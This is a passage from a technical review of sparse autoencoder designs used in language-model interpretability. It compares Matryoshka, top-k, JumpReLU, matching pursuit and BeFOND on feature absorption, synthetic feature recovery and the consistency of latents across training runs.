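Training took about 50% longer. At higher L0, both designs gave about the same language model loss when the model ran on their reconstructions, despite the lower variance explained.

But the first prefix is a narrow dictionary, so it is prone to mixing. In the example, tilting the general latent to (0.97, 0.23) lowers the first prefix's total error from 20 to 15.3, just as it did for the one-latent autoencoder. Chanin and colleagues therefore weighted each prefix's loss separately. Absorption subtracts child features from the general latent's encoder weights and mixing adds them, so an intermediate loss weight can make the two errors roughly cancel. In a synthetic test with one parent and three children, a loss weight of 0.25 on the inner prefix gave a nearly perfect dictionary.

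A Matryoshka variant tested on Gemma gave each of five dictionary prefixes 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so the weights were 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1. It beat both the standard Matryoshka and the ordinary design on several measures, but not on a test of removing misleading cues. A single weight per prefix cannot balance the errors for every feature at once.

Absorption may also not be the main reason latents fail to activate. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) studied latents that turn off when an added adjective makes a prompt more specific. The pattern was broadly similar in Matryoshka and other autoencoders. Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption, so they should have lost fewer latents if absorption were the main cause.

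### Atomic features

If splitting and absorption get worse with width, larger dictionaries should gradually lose their general latents. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that larger dictionaries instead keep most of what smaller ones learn and add rarer features. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K features from one fixed set, which they call atomic features. A dictionary too small for the whole set should then learn the most common ones. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is present, and T(m) the sum of these shares for all features outside the m most common. They prove that a dictionary of m latents recovers feature i if

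pᵢ ≥ C × T(m),

where C does not depend on m. As m grows, T(m) falls and rarer features meet the condition, while the common ones continue to meet it.

The theorem requires the right sparsity, a reconstruction error close to the best possible, and features that sometimes occur without each other. Hierarchies break the last condition, because a child feature such as "snake" never occurs without its parent, "starts with S". A second theorem shows that, for hierarchies, a large enough dictionary has latents that are active on the right inputs for both parents and children. These guarantees cover only a small part of a large dictionary, though the researchers recovered far more in simulations.

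They tested the theory on embedding models from Google and Nvidia, which turn a whole text into one vector. The top-k autoencoders had from 512 to 131,072 latents. A latent counted as persistent if every larger dictionary had a latent whose decoder direction matched its own with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73% persisted for the Google model and 69% for the Nvidia model. With 32,768 latents, the figures were 48% and 39%. More common latents were generally more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

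Dictionaries trained on different text collections shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components. This suggests that similarity between the texts is not the only cause of the overlap.

The researchers also found general latents that disappeared and then returned, such as the one for words that start with "a" in the Google model.

| Width | Active latents (k) | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
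|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

*Share of words on which the general "a" latent was active.*

At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" were active on most of these words in place of the general "a" latent, and their decoder directions included part of the general "a" direction. Peng and colleagues call these blended directions molecules. At 131,072 latents, the specific latents were still there, but the general one was active again. A dictionary with room for one latent per family learns the general direction, a somewhat larger one learns blends of the general direction with each specific one, and a large enough one can separate them. Peng and colleagues treated the latents of the largest dictionary as the atomic features, so this analysis can't rule out that those latents would divide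 further.

### Whether both accounts can hold

The largest dictionary in the table also had four times as many active latents (k), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dictionary size. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries the same k as the largest, the general "a" latent no longer disappeared. They suggest that splitting may result mainly from too low an L0.

This makes the two accounts compatible. With a low L0, a wider dictionary has more specific latents that can absorb general ones. If L0 is high enough, "snake" can activate both of its latents, so merging them helps less. The absorption rate of 0.49 came from a dictionary with 65,536 latents and an L0 of only 40.

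The accounts also make different assumptions about feature strength. In the "snake" example, both features always have strength 1, so one merged latent reconstructs them perfectly. The theorem for hierarchies assumes that parent and child features occur in many combinations of strengths. If the strengths for "snake" are sometimes (1, 1) and sometimes (1, 0.5), no single direction fits both cases, and two latents reconstruct them better.

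With an L1 penalty, adding latents can keep lowering the loss however wide the dictionary becomes. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) notes that, with unlimited width, one optimal solution gives every data point its own latent. When the data have a simpler structure, an optimal dictionary can use fewer latents. For points arranged in a cross, an optimal dictionary used only 4 of its 30 latents, one for each arm.

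The persistence figures are weak evidence against absorption. In the "snake" example, absorption leaves the general latent's decoder direction unchanged. The merged "snake" direction still has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the correct one, just enough to count as a match. Matching latents by the correlation between their activations gave persistence of 60% and 66% for the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, but that test is also lenient. If 10% of words start with S, a latent that doesn't activate on a fifth of them still has a correlation of about 0.88 with one that activates on them all.

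Tests with known labels are more convincing. Peng and colleagues looked for the latent that best detected each word prefix, country, continent and biological group. Average F1 scores were highest at 65,536 or 131,072 latents for both general and specific categories. But these results come from embeddings of whole texts, whereas the absorption measurements come from the residual stream. No one has yet tested whether general latents also return in the residual stream when L0 rises with width.

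## What each design recovers when the true features are known

On synthetic data, researchers can check a dictionary against every true feature, but the main studies that do so rank the designs differently. The activation rules, the data and the training recipes all contribute to the disagreement.

### The region where a latent is active

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each activation rule suits one arrangement of features. It describes a rule as a projection, which replaces the pre-activations with the nearest point in a permitted set. For a ReLU, the set contains every vector without negative entries, so (3, 1.2, −0.5) becomes (3, 1.2, 0). For top-k, the set contains only those with at most k nonzero entries, so with k = 1 the same vector becomes (3, 0, 0). JumpReLU combines a ReLU with a projection onto vectors of zeros and ones, which switches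 each latent on or off.

The permitted set determines where in activation space a latent can be active. A ReLU latent is active wherever wᵢ·x + bᵢ is positive. This region is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, and a JumpReLU threshold only shifts that boundary. Such a latent can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else.

Suppose three groups of inputs lie on a line at positions 1, 2 and 3. Any half-space that contains position 2 also contains 1 or 3, so no ReLU latent can be active on the middle group alone. A top-k latent can, because top-k keeps only the k largest pre-activations. If three latents have the pre-activations 1.5, x and 2x − 2.5, the first is largest at position 1, the second at position 2 and the third at position 3, so with k = 1 a different latent is active for each group.

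Hindupur and colleagues describe the top-k regions as unions of pyramids, which suit concepts that differ in angle. The description is exact only if the encoder has no biases. Doubling an activation then doubles every pre-activation and leaves their order unchanged, so only its direction determines which latents are active. The example above uses biases to separate groups that share a direction. Top-k also activates the same number of latents on every input, which suits concepts that all span the same number of dimensions.

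The half-space limit applies to single latents. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that one ReLU latent can separate a concept if and only if the convex hull of the concept's points (the smallest convex region containing them) does not touch that of all other points. For several latents read together, it is enough that no other points lie in or right up against the concept's hull. In the example, one latent could be active above 1.5 and another below 2.5, so both are active only on the middle group. The proof shows that such latents can exist, but not that training finds them.

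### Clusters, grammar and images

Hindupur and colleagues tested the half-space prediction on clusters of points in a plane. A straight line could separate the clusters far from the origin, but not those close to it. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 score of 1 on one of the far clusters, but at most 0.5 on one of the near ones. Top-k did somewhat poorly on both, although its best latent isolated the far cluster quite well.

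A second test used five clusters that spread over 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. Top-k explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded that cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the larger clusters and reached 80% on nearly all of them.

The team then trained small transformers on sentences from an artificial grammar, with parts of speech as the concepts. Top-k needed a different k to reconstruct each part of speech well. ReLU and JumpReLU had lower F1 scores than the team's own design, and their scores peaked at a different sparsity for each part of speech.

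That design, SpaDE (sparsemax distance encoder), replaces dot products with distances. Each latent has a prototype pᵢ, which is a point in activation space, and the code is

z = sparsemax(−λ‖x − p₁‖², …, −λ‖x − pₙ‖²).

Sparsemax returns the nearest vector whose entries are non-negative and sum to 1. It subtracts the same number from every entry and sets negative results to zero. For squared distances of 0.2, 0.6 and 3, the code is (0.7, 0.3, 0) with λ = 1 and (1, 0, 0) with λ = 3. The number of active latents can therefore vary between inputs, and each latent responds to a neighbourhood instead of a half-space. A penalty of Σ zᵢ‖x − pᵢ‖² pulls active prototypes towards the data.

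SpaDE had latents with an F1 score of 1 for both the near and the far cluster, and its best latents also scored 1 in the grammar test. On activations from the vision model DINOv2, it had the most selective latents for all ten image classes.

These tests suit SpaDE because each input belongs to exactly one concept, a restriction the team acknowledges, but a token such as "Canada" may carry several features at once. SpaDE can blend prototypes, but their weights must sum to 1, so it cannot just add one feature's contribution to another's. It may also split a concept among overly specialised latents, as it did with one cluster in the plane.

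### 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions

In the two larger benchmarks, by contrast, every activation is a sum of feature directions. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Each activation combined about 20 of them, with strengths around 1, and the features occurred independently. The dictionaries had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data.

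| Design | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 features) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, the three designs that failed still explained about 67% of the variance. With unequal frequencies, all four explained about 71%, so this measure did not reflect that top-k had recovered about five times as many features as the others.

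In the unequal case, each feature appeared in between about 0.0003% and 6% of inputs, and the designs recovered almost only the most common features. A design that recovered exactly the most common 43% would cover about 99% of all feature occurrences in this data, while one that recovered the most common 7–9% would cover only 50–60%. Top-k therefore mostly missed features that hardly ever occur, while the others missed features that account for much of the data. Matryoshka recovered a few more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones.

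The data are hard for a single-pass encoder. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in magnitude, so the other 19 features on an input together add interference of roughly 0.5 to each latent's reading. Even if the encoder used the true directions, dozens of the 3,180 absent features would appear stronger than a typical feature that is present. A trained encoder can cancel only part of this interference. The causes of feature mixing discussed earlier do not explain the failures, because the features were uncorrelated, the dictionary had room for all of them, and L0 was correct.

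Top-k faces the same interference but still recovered nearly every feature in the equal case. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit on the number of active features per input leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. They did not test this explanation separately. The true number of active features usually varies between about 11 and 29, so a fixed budget of 20 is wrong for most inputs.

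### Correlated and hierarchical features

*SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 features present in each input. The most common features occur in up to 40% of inputs and the rarest in about 0.05%. Two thirds of the features belong to parent-child hierarchies, in which children of the same parent never occur together. Features are also weakly correlated. The benchmark's dictionaries have 4,096 latents, on the assumption that real dictionaries also have fewer latents than a language model has features.

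The team matched each latent to the feature with the most similar direction and calculated the latent's F1 score as a detector of that feature. To get the direction match, they paired latents and features one to one and averaged the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs.

Matryoshka did best on both measures, with a peak F1 of about 0.88, despite explaining relatively little variance. JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed about equally well, with nearly identical F1 scores at L0 values of 20 and 25. In all designs, raising L0 made latents miss fewer occurrences of their features but activate more often when the features were absent. Public autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B showed the same trade-off in the first-letter tests.

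Linear classifiers trained with labels reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The comparison somewhat favours these classifiers, because the team tuned a separate threshold for each one. Even so, flat boundaries can separate most of these features, so the half-space limit does not explain why the autoencoders fell short.

The team varied how much a feature's strength changes from one input to the next. More variation improved every design's direction match but lowered F1, because weak occurrences of a feature are hard to distinguish from interference. When strengths varied widely, the L1 penalty gave the best direction match, although it did poorly on the standard benchmark. The team could not explain this result.

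### Why the rankings differ

| | Korznikov and colleagues | *SynthSAEBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 100 | 768 |
| True features | 3,200 | 16,384 |
| Latents | 3,200 | 4,096 |
| Average overlap with the most similar other feature | About 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Relations between features | None | Correlations and hierarchies |
| Designs in only one of the studies | Top-k | L1, matching pursuit |

*SynthSAEBench* did not include plain top-k, so its ranking cannot contradict top-k's lead. Its features also had a hierarchy, unlike those in the other study. This gives Matryoshka an advantage because its loss protects general latents from absorption.

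Superposition is also stronger in 100 dimensions than in the benchmark's 768. The benchmark's formula for random directions gives an overlap of 0.36 in 100 dimensions, more than twice the benchmark's own value. The other features on an input add interference of roughly 0.5 times a typical feature's strength in 100 dimensions, but only about 0.2 times in 768. Absent features therefore rarely look as strong as present ones in the benchmark, which helps explain why linear classifiers work so well on it.

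A later comparison shows the effect of dictionary width more clearly. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained several designs on a slightly simpler version of the benchmark, both with 4,096 latents and with one latent per feature. They also retuned three of the full-width designs by changing L0, lowering the learning rate towards the end of training and adding measures against dead latents.

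| Design | 4,096 latents | 16,384 latents | 16,384 latents, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.60 | 0.65 | – |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| JumpReLU | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Matryoshka | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

*Direction match. The retuned results come from one training run each.*

With the original recipes, L1 went from last place to first when the dictionary had room for every feature. The scores in the first two columns are not directly comparable, because a full-width dictionary must also match the rarest features. Dead latents were a major problem. Almost half of JumpReLU's 16,384 latents never activated, compared with about 1% of L1's.

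Retuning raised the scores of the other three designs well above L1's, so much of their failure at full width came from the training recipe rather than the activation rule. The very low recovery in the 100-dimensional study may have a similar cause, although the stronger interference there could make the same changes less effective.

Differences in the data cannot fully explain the results. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on *SynthSAEBench*, top-k again scored highest, this time on the average similarity between true features and their closest latents. With k = 20, top-k scored 0.64, JumpReLU 0.44, BatchTopK 0.32 and Matryoshka 0.31. With k = 100, top-k rose to 0.83, and Matryoshka was still last at 0.38.

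Matryoshka thus ranked first in one study and last in the other on the same benchmark. The studies measured similarity differently, but that alone is unlikely to reverse the order, and differences in training are a more likely cause. The benchmark's team tuned JumpReLU for synthetic data and gave each Matryoshka prefix its own loss for reviving dead latents. In a direct comparison, this per-prefix loss produced better Matryoshka dictionaries than the standard loss, especially at low L0. Neither study tested whether these training choices explain the different rankings.

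Top-k's lead also remains unexplained. Top-k differs from BatchTopK only in applying the limit to each input instead of the whole batch, yet top-k recovered nearly every feature in the 100-dimensional test, while BatchTopK recovered three. Korznikov and colleagues consider the lead an artifact of their simplified data, because on Gemma 2 2B, top-k autoencoders with partly random, frozen weights stayed competitive with fully trained ones. But top-k also led on the more realistic benchmark. Training top-k and carefully tuned versions of the other designs on the same data would show whether the advantage is real.

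### Selecting latents one after another

All the designs so far compute every pre-activation from the original activation. A matching pursuit autoencoder instead selects latents in sequence, and after each choice it subtracts what that latent explains. It has no separate encoder. Starting with the activation as the residual r, it repeats these steps k times:

1. Take the dot product of r with every decoder direction, each of length 1.
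2. Select the latent with the largest dot product and add that number to its value.
3. Subtract the latent's contribution from r.

In the earlier example with decoder directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), top-2 kept both latents for the activation (3, 0), although only the first was needed. Matching pursuit selects the first latent and subtracts (3, 0), which leaves a residual of zero, so the second latent stays inactive.

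Each step reduces the squared error by the square of the selected dot product, so extra steps never make the reconstruction worse. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that the error kept falling with more steps, whereas the error of ReLU autoencoders leveled off. After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the latest direction, though not necessarily to earlier ones.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduced this autoencoder for hierarchical features. If the direction for "animal" is perpendicular to those for particular animals, subtracting it leaves the information about the particular animal intact for later steps. Directions at the same level of the hierarchy can still overlap.

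Selecting the largest dot product can also select the wrong feature. Suppose a dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and the blended direction (0.71, 0.71). If only the first two features are present, each with strength 1, the activation's dot products with the three directions are 1, 1 and 1.41. Matching pursuit selects the blend, which reconstructs the activation in one step.

On *SynthSAEBench*, matching pursuit explained more variance than any other design, but its F1 scores and direction match were poor. The researchers then varied the amount of superposition by changing the number of dimensions. As superposition increased, matching pursuit explained more variance and the other designs explained less, but matching pursuit's F1 scores and direction match fell. The researchers concluded that matching pursuit was fitting accidental overlaps between features.

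A narrow dictionary makes this easy. Suppose a feature along (0.6, 0.8) has no latent of its own, but there is a latent along (1, 0). Selecting that latent with a value of 0.6 reduces the squared error from 1 to 0.64, even though the latent's own feature is absent. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, many features have no latent, so later steps have many of these features left to fit.

At full width, by contrast, Vafaii and colleagues measured a direction match of 0.81 for matching pursuit, well above the 0.48–0.65 of the standard designs with their original recipes. Only about 2 of its 16,384 latents were dead. Superposition also changed the ranking in their narrow dictionaries. In 768 dimensions, matching pursuit scored 0.71 and trailed BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. In 256 dimensions, where features overlap more, it scored 0.68 and the other three scored 0.49–0.56. Matching pursuit's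 poor result on the standard benchmark therefore does not show that sequential selection recovers features badly in general.

### Inference as natural gradient flow

The method that Vafaii and colleagues introduced, BeFOND, also has no separate encoder but revises all its latents together. Each latent is on or off, and the method estimates the probability rᵢ that latent i is on. It stores this as the log-odds uᵢ = ln(rᵢ ÷ (1 − rᵢ)) and changes them at the rate

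dᵢ·x − Σ (dᵢ·dⱼ)rⱼ − ½‖dᵢ‖² − β(uᵢ − u₀ᵢ),

where the sum covers all other latents j and the noise has variance 1. The first term is the evidence for latent i in the activation. The second subtracts the evidence that other active latents already account for, and the third sets a minimum for what remains. The last term pulls the estimate back towards the log-odds expected before seeing the activation, u₀ᵢ.

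The second term produces "explaining away". A wet lawn could be due to rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes much more likely, and the lawn is no longer good evidence for the sprinkler. In the team's numerical version, learning that the roof is wet lowers the exact probability of the sprinkler from 29% to 3%. BeFOND's estimate falls from 23% to 2%. The estimate from the best encoder that computes each latent from a single dot product falls only from 14% to 6%.

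Vafaii and colleagues prove that such an encoder cannot give the exact probability for a latent whose direction partly overlaps another's. The result covers L1, JumpReLU, gated autoencoders with shared directions, and BatchTopK with a fixed threshold, but not top-k, where each latent's state depends on all the other pre-activations.

The natural gradient measures the size of an update by the change in the probabilities that the parameters represent, whereas ordinary gradient descent measures it by the change in the parameters themselves. BeFOND uses the natural gradient for the dictionary as well, mainly to help rare features. A feature present on 0.05% of inputs affects the average gradient 1/800 as often as one present on 40%. In the team's idealised analysis, ordinary gradient descent therefore takes at least 800 times as long to correct the slowest errors as the fastest. With Adam, the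 ratio is still at least about 28, while the natural gradient corrects all errors at the same rate. The analysis assumes that the latents' estimated probabilities stay fixed and match their expected statistics.

The following results come from full-width dictionaries on the simplified benchmark. One of the methods updates its latents repeatedly but learns the dictionary with Adam.

| Design | Direction match | F1, all features | F1, rarest quarter | Dead latents |
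|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, retuned | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 504 |
| JumpReLU, retuned | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 367 |
| Matryoshka, retuned | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 495 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 2 |
| Repeated inference with Adam | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 570 |
| BeFOND | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0–1 |

BeFOND's largest advantage is on rare features. It also had the highest direction match with 4,096 latents, at 0.81 compared with 0.76 for Matryoshka. In 384 dimensions it still scored 0.80, while BatchTopK and Matryoshka fell to 0.62.

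A separate experiment tested explaining away directly. In 256 dimensions, the direction match rose from 0.28 when the latents could not influence one another to 0.69 when active latents could suppress overlapping ones. But repeated inference is not enough by itself, since the version with Adam did much worse than BeFOND at full width. Vafaii and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which better inference on an already trained dictionary failed to close the gap in feature recovery.

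The benchmark suits on-off latents because most of its features have a fairly constant strength when they are present. Features whose strength varies widely would be a harder test. Training with on-off latents took 12–14 times as long as training BatchTopK.

BeFOND's gains on Gemma 2 2B were smaller. With 524,288 latents, it scored 0.83 on the RAVEL test of selective changes, compared with 0.75 for BatchTopK. Classifiers that used one latent were right 78.9% of the time with BeFOND and 77.4% with Matryoshka. With five latents, the methods were almost equally accurate.

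## Whether two training runs find the same features

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, but researchers can train the same autoencoder twice with different seeds, the numbers that set a run's random starting point, and compare the two dictionaries. If the latents are the model's own features, the second run should find them again. If it doesn't, either some latents are products of the random start or each run finds only some of the features.

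Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers reuse published dictionaries and base steering and ablation experiments on individual latents. If those latents depend on the random seed, the conclusions of these experiments may too.

### Matching latents across runs

The order of the latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so latent 12 in one run has no special relation to latent 12 in another. Most studies pair latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. Suppose run A has the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and run B has (0.96, 0.28) and (0, 1). Both of A's latents are closest to B's first one, with similarities of 0.96 and 0.94. One-to-one matching gives each latent a different partner and maximizes the total similarity, which here results in pairs with similarities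 of 0.96 and 0.60.

Many studies count a latent as shared if its match has a similarity of at least 0.7. By that rule, nearest-neighbour matching finds a counterpart for both of A's latents, while one-to-one matching finds a counterpart for only one. On trained dictionaries, however, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the two methods matched almost the same latents.

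Other choices about how to match features and score the matches matter more. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, match encoder weights and decoder directions separately. Their count is strict and includes a pair only if both matchings agree on it and both similarities exceed 0.7. Song and colleagues instead report the average similarity of the matched pairs. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average, the share above 0.7 and the strict count, which makes its results easier to compare with those of other studies.

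Even random dictionaries contain some similar directions, so an average match needs a baseline. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu reports an average best match of 0.73 for a small transformer with 128 dimensions. This was 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries, which was therefore about 0.30.

Training procedures can also create agreement unrelated to the language model. When Liu restarted dead latents during training, average agreement briefly jumped to 0.89, then fell below the level reached without restarts. Archetypal autoencoders, which tie their decoder directions to the training data, are reported to be stable, but Brzozowski and Chung attribute this stability to a shared starting point.

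### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose trained top-k autoencoders on MLP outputs, using the same data in the same order for every run. On Llama 3 8B, only 30% of about 131,000 latents had a counterpart in a second run, compared with 42% of 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Wider dictionaries and larger k reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

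Many of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model using that description could tell active from inactive examples 87% of the time. Its similarity to the latent it was paired with in the other run was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

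Song and colleagues reply that much higher consistency is possible. They trained seven designs on the residual stream of Pythia-160M and chose the settings that made each design most consistent. Top-k reached an average similarity of about 0.80. Agreement was broad, with 83% of pairs above 0.58, though the average does not show what share of latents recurred. A language model rated the similarity of these pairs' descriptions 8.3 out of 10, compared with 1.7 for the least similar pairs. Rare latents were less consistent, with an average similarity of 0.51 in the rarest group and 0.96 in the most frequent.

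The two results are compatible because the dictionaries in the second study were an eighth as wide as the one for Llama, came from a different part of the model and had settings tuned for consistency.

The studies differ on which design is more repeatable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between runs with L1 than with top-k at similar sparsity, and Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on GPT-2. In the table, a latent is stable if it reappears in at least 95% of other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

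| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Top-k | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |

L1's worse reconstruction alone does not explain its stability. With an L0 of 91, L1 explained about as much variance as top-k with 32 active latents, but it still had far more stable latents.

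Song and colleagues found the reverse, with top-k and BatchTopK more consistent between runs than L1. Their L1 dictionaries contained many rarely active latents that differed between runs, which lowered the average consistency. Song and colleagues also did not hold sparsity equal across designs when choosing settings. These differences may account for part of the disagreement, but no study has isolated the cause.

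Some instability comes from stopping training too early. In Liu's small transformer, trained on arithmetic modulo 113, reconstruction error levelled off after 20 passes through the data, while agreement between top-k dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000. But longer training does not remove all of the instability. When Gerasimov and colleagues extended training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first, then levelled off near 8%.

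### Unstable latents in reproducible subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 top-k autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 to see what the unstable latents are. Unstable latents were active less than half as often as stable ones and tended to respond to spelling, such as words beginning with "Tor". Stable latents more often responded to phrases and grammatical roles, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Removing unstable latents did little harm to reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many of them to compensate for their lower frequency.

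The individual directions changed from run to run, but they spanned largely the same space. The main axes of the unstable directions in one run described the unstable directions in other runs almost as well as those runs' own axes did. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run also worked on other runs.

A rotation can produce this pattern, as it does with PCA axes. The team generated data from 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in one plane. Top-k autoencoders found the other 80 in nearly every run. Latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because different runs divided the plane differently.

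In GPT-2, the shared region is much larger than a plane. By the team's measure, the unstable directions occupied 59–65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. A random subspace of that size would capture around 60% of a random direction's squared length, so some overlap between runs is unavoidable. The team says the mechanism need not explain every unstable latent.

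In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that latents in crowded parts of the dictionary were more stable between runs for sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M activations. They had expected these latents to change the most, which might seem likely if runs differ mainly by rotation. They measured crowding as a latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable latent, the stable one was more crowded 82% of the time. Activation frequency identified the stable one only 61% of the time, while combining six statistics from a single run identified it 87% of the time.

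A latent with close neighbours could have been matched to a neighbour of its true counterpart, so Lim and colleagues compared activations on the same text. Matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, while second-best matches had almost no correlation. Stability depended on k, however. About 64% of latents were stable with k = 64 and 56% with k = 128, but only 3% with k = 256, where most latents were hardly ever active.

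Combining several runs can produce a more repeatable dictionary than any single run. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the directions from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept those that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary top-k autoencoder and had far fewer unstable latents.

### A direction with most of the variance

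Delisle and Tan found that in many models, the latents that matter most to the language model are the least repeatable across training runs. They ranked latents by how much the language model's loss rose when they set each one to zero in the reconstruction. In five models, 43–48 of the top 50 had no counterpart in another run, compared with 19–27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

The cause is massive activations, extremely large values that language models produce in a few coordinates on certain tokens, often the first token of a text. As a result, the first principal component accounted for about 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models tested.

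Top-k can reconstruct such a direction equally well in many ways. Suppose an activation is (10, 0, 0). One latent along (1, 0, 0) can reconstruct it with a value of 10. Two latents along (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) can also reconstruct it, each with a value of 8.33, because their second coordinates cancel. Another run might use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). All three solutions have zero error, but each direction in one pair has a similarity of only 0.36 with each direction in the other.

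The example also shows why these latents look important. Setting one of the first pair to zero leaves (5, 6.67, 0) or (5, −6.67, 0), which has a large sideways error absent from the original activation. When Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each latent's contribution, they reproduced 88–100% of the damage caused by zeroing the latent in four models. These latents made up about 1% of a dictionary, and at most 2.6% of them recurred in another run.

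The effect depends on the design, as the following table shows.

| Model | Variance in the dominant direction | Top-k | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6% | 33% | 32% | 47% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 17.5% | 11.5% | 11% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56% | 62% | 61% | 99% | 97% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10% | 14% | 12% | 86% | 98.5% |
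| Pythia-6.9B | 95.7% | 10% | 18% | 26% | 15% | 97% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.4% | 9% | 9.5% | 14.5% | 87% | 96.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 80.5% | 72.5% | 76% | 79% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 90% | 90% | 75% | 63% | 95% |

*Share of the 50 most important latents with a counterpart in another run. JumpReLU used scheduled thresholds instead of learned ones.*

The gated results are less certain than the others. One Qwen run failed, and on Pythia-6.9B a slightly stronger penalty raised the figure from 15% to 77%.

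### Adding a small L1 term

An L1 penalty distinguishes between solutions that are equal under top-k. In the example, the single aligned latent has a total activation of 10, while each pair has a total of 16.67. Delisle and Tan therefore added a small L1 penalty to top-k autoencoders on GPT-2.

| Strength of the L1 term | Top-50 sharing | L0 | Variance unexplained outside the dominant direction |
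|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 64.00 | 13.94% |
| 0.03 | 14.8% | 63.97 | 13.89% |
| 0.1 | 52.1% | 63.80 | 13.87% |
| 0.3 | 94.9% | 63.47 | 13.87% |

Repeatability thus rose greatly with almost no loss of sparsity or reconstruction quality. The number of partly aligned latents also rose, from 65 to about 1,300 per run, whereas the simple example would suggest that the penalty replaces them with a single aligned one. The share of them that recurred rose from 3% to 72%, so the penalty seems to have made the whole arrangement of latents more repeatable.

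The best strength for the L1 penalty also depends on the other training settings. In a separate GPT-2 experiment with different settings, a penalty of 0.3 left almost no latents active. Starting one latent along the dominant direction, without the penalty, raised sharing between runs from 5.5% to 68% but made reconstruction worse.

### Correcting the variance explained

The dominant direction distorts reconstruction scores too. Let w be its share of the variance. The total variance unexplained, U, is a weighted average of the fraction unexplained along that direction, U₁, and the fraction unexplained everywhere else, U_rest:

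U = w U₁ + (1 − w) U_rest.

If the autoencoder rebuilds the dominant direction almost perfectly, U₁ is close to zero, so

U_rest ≈ U ÷ (1 − w).

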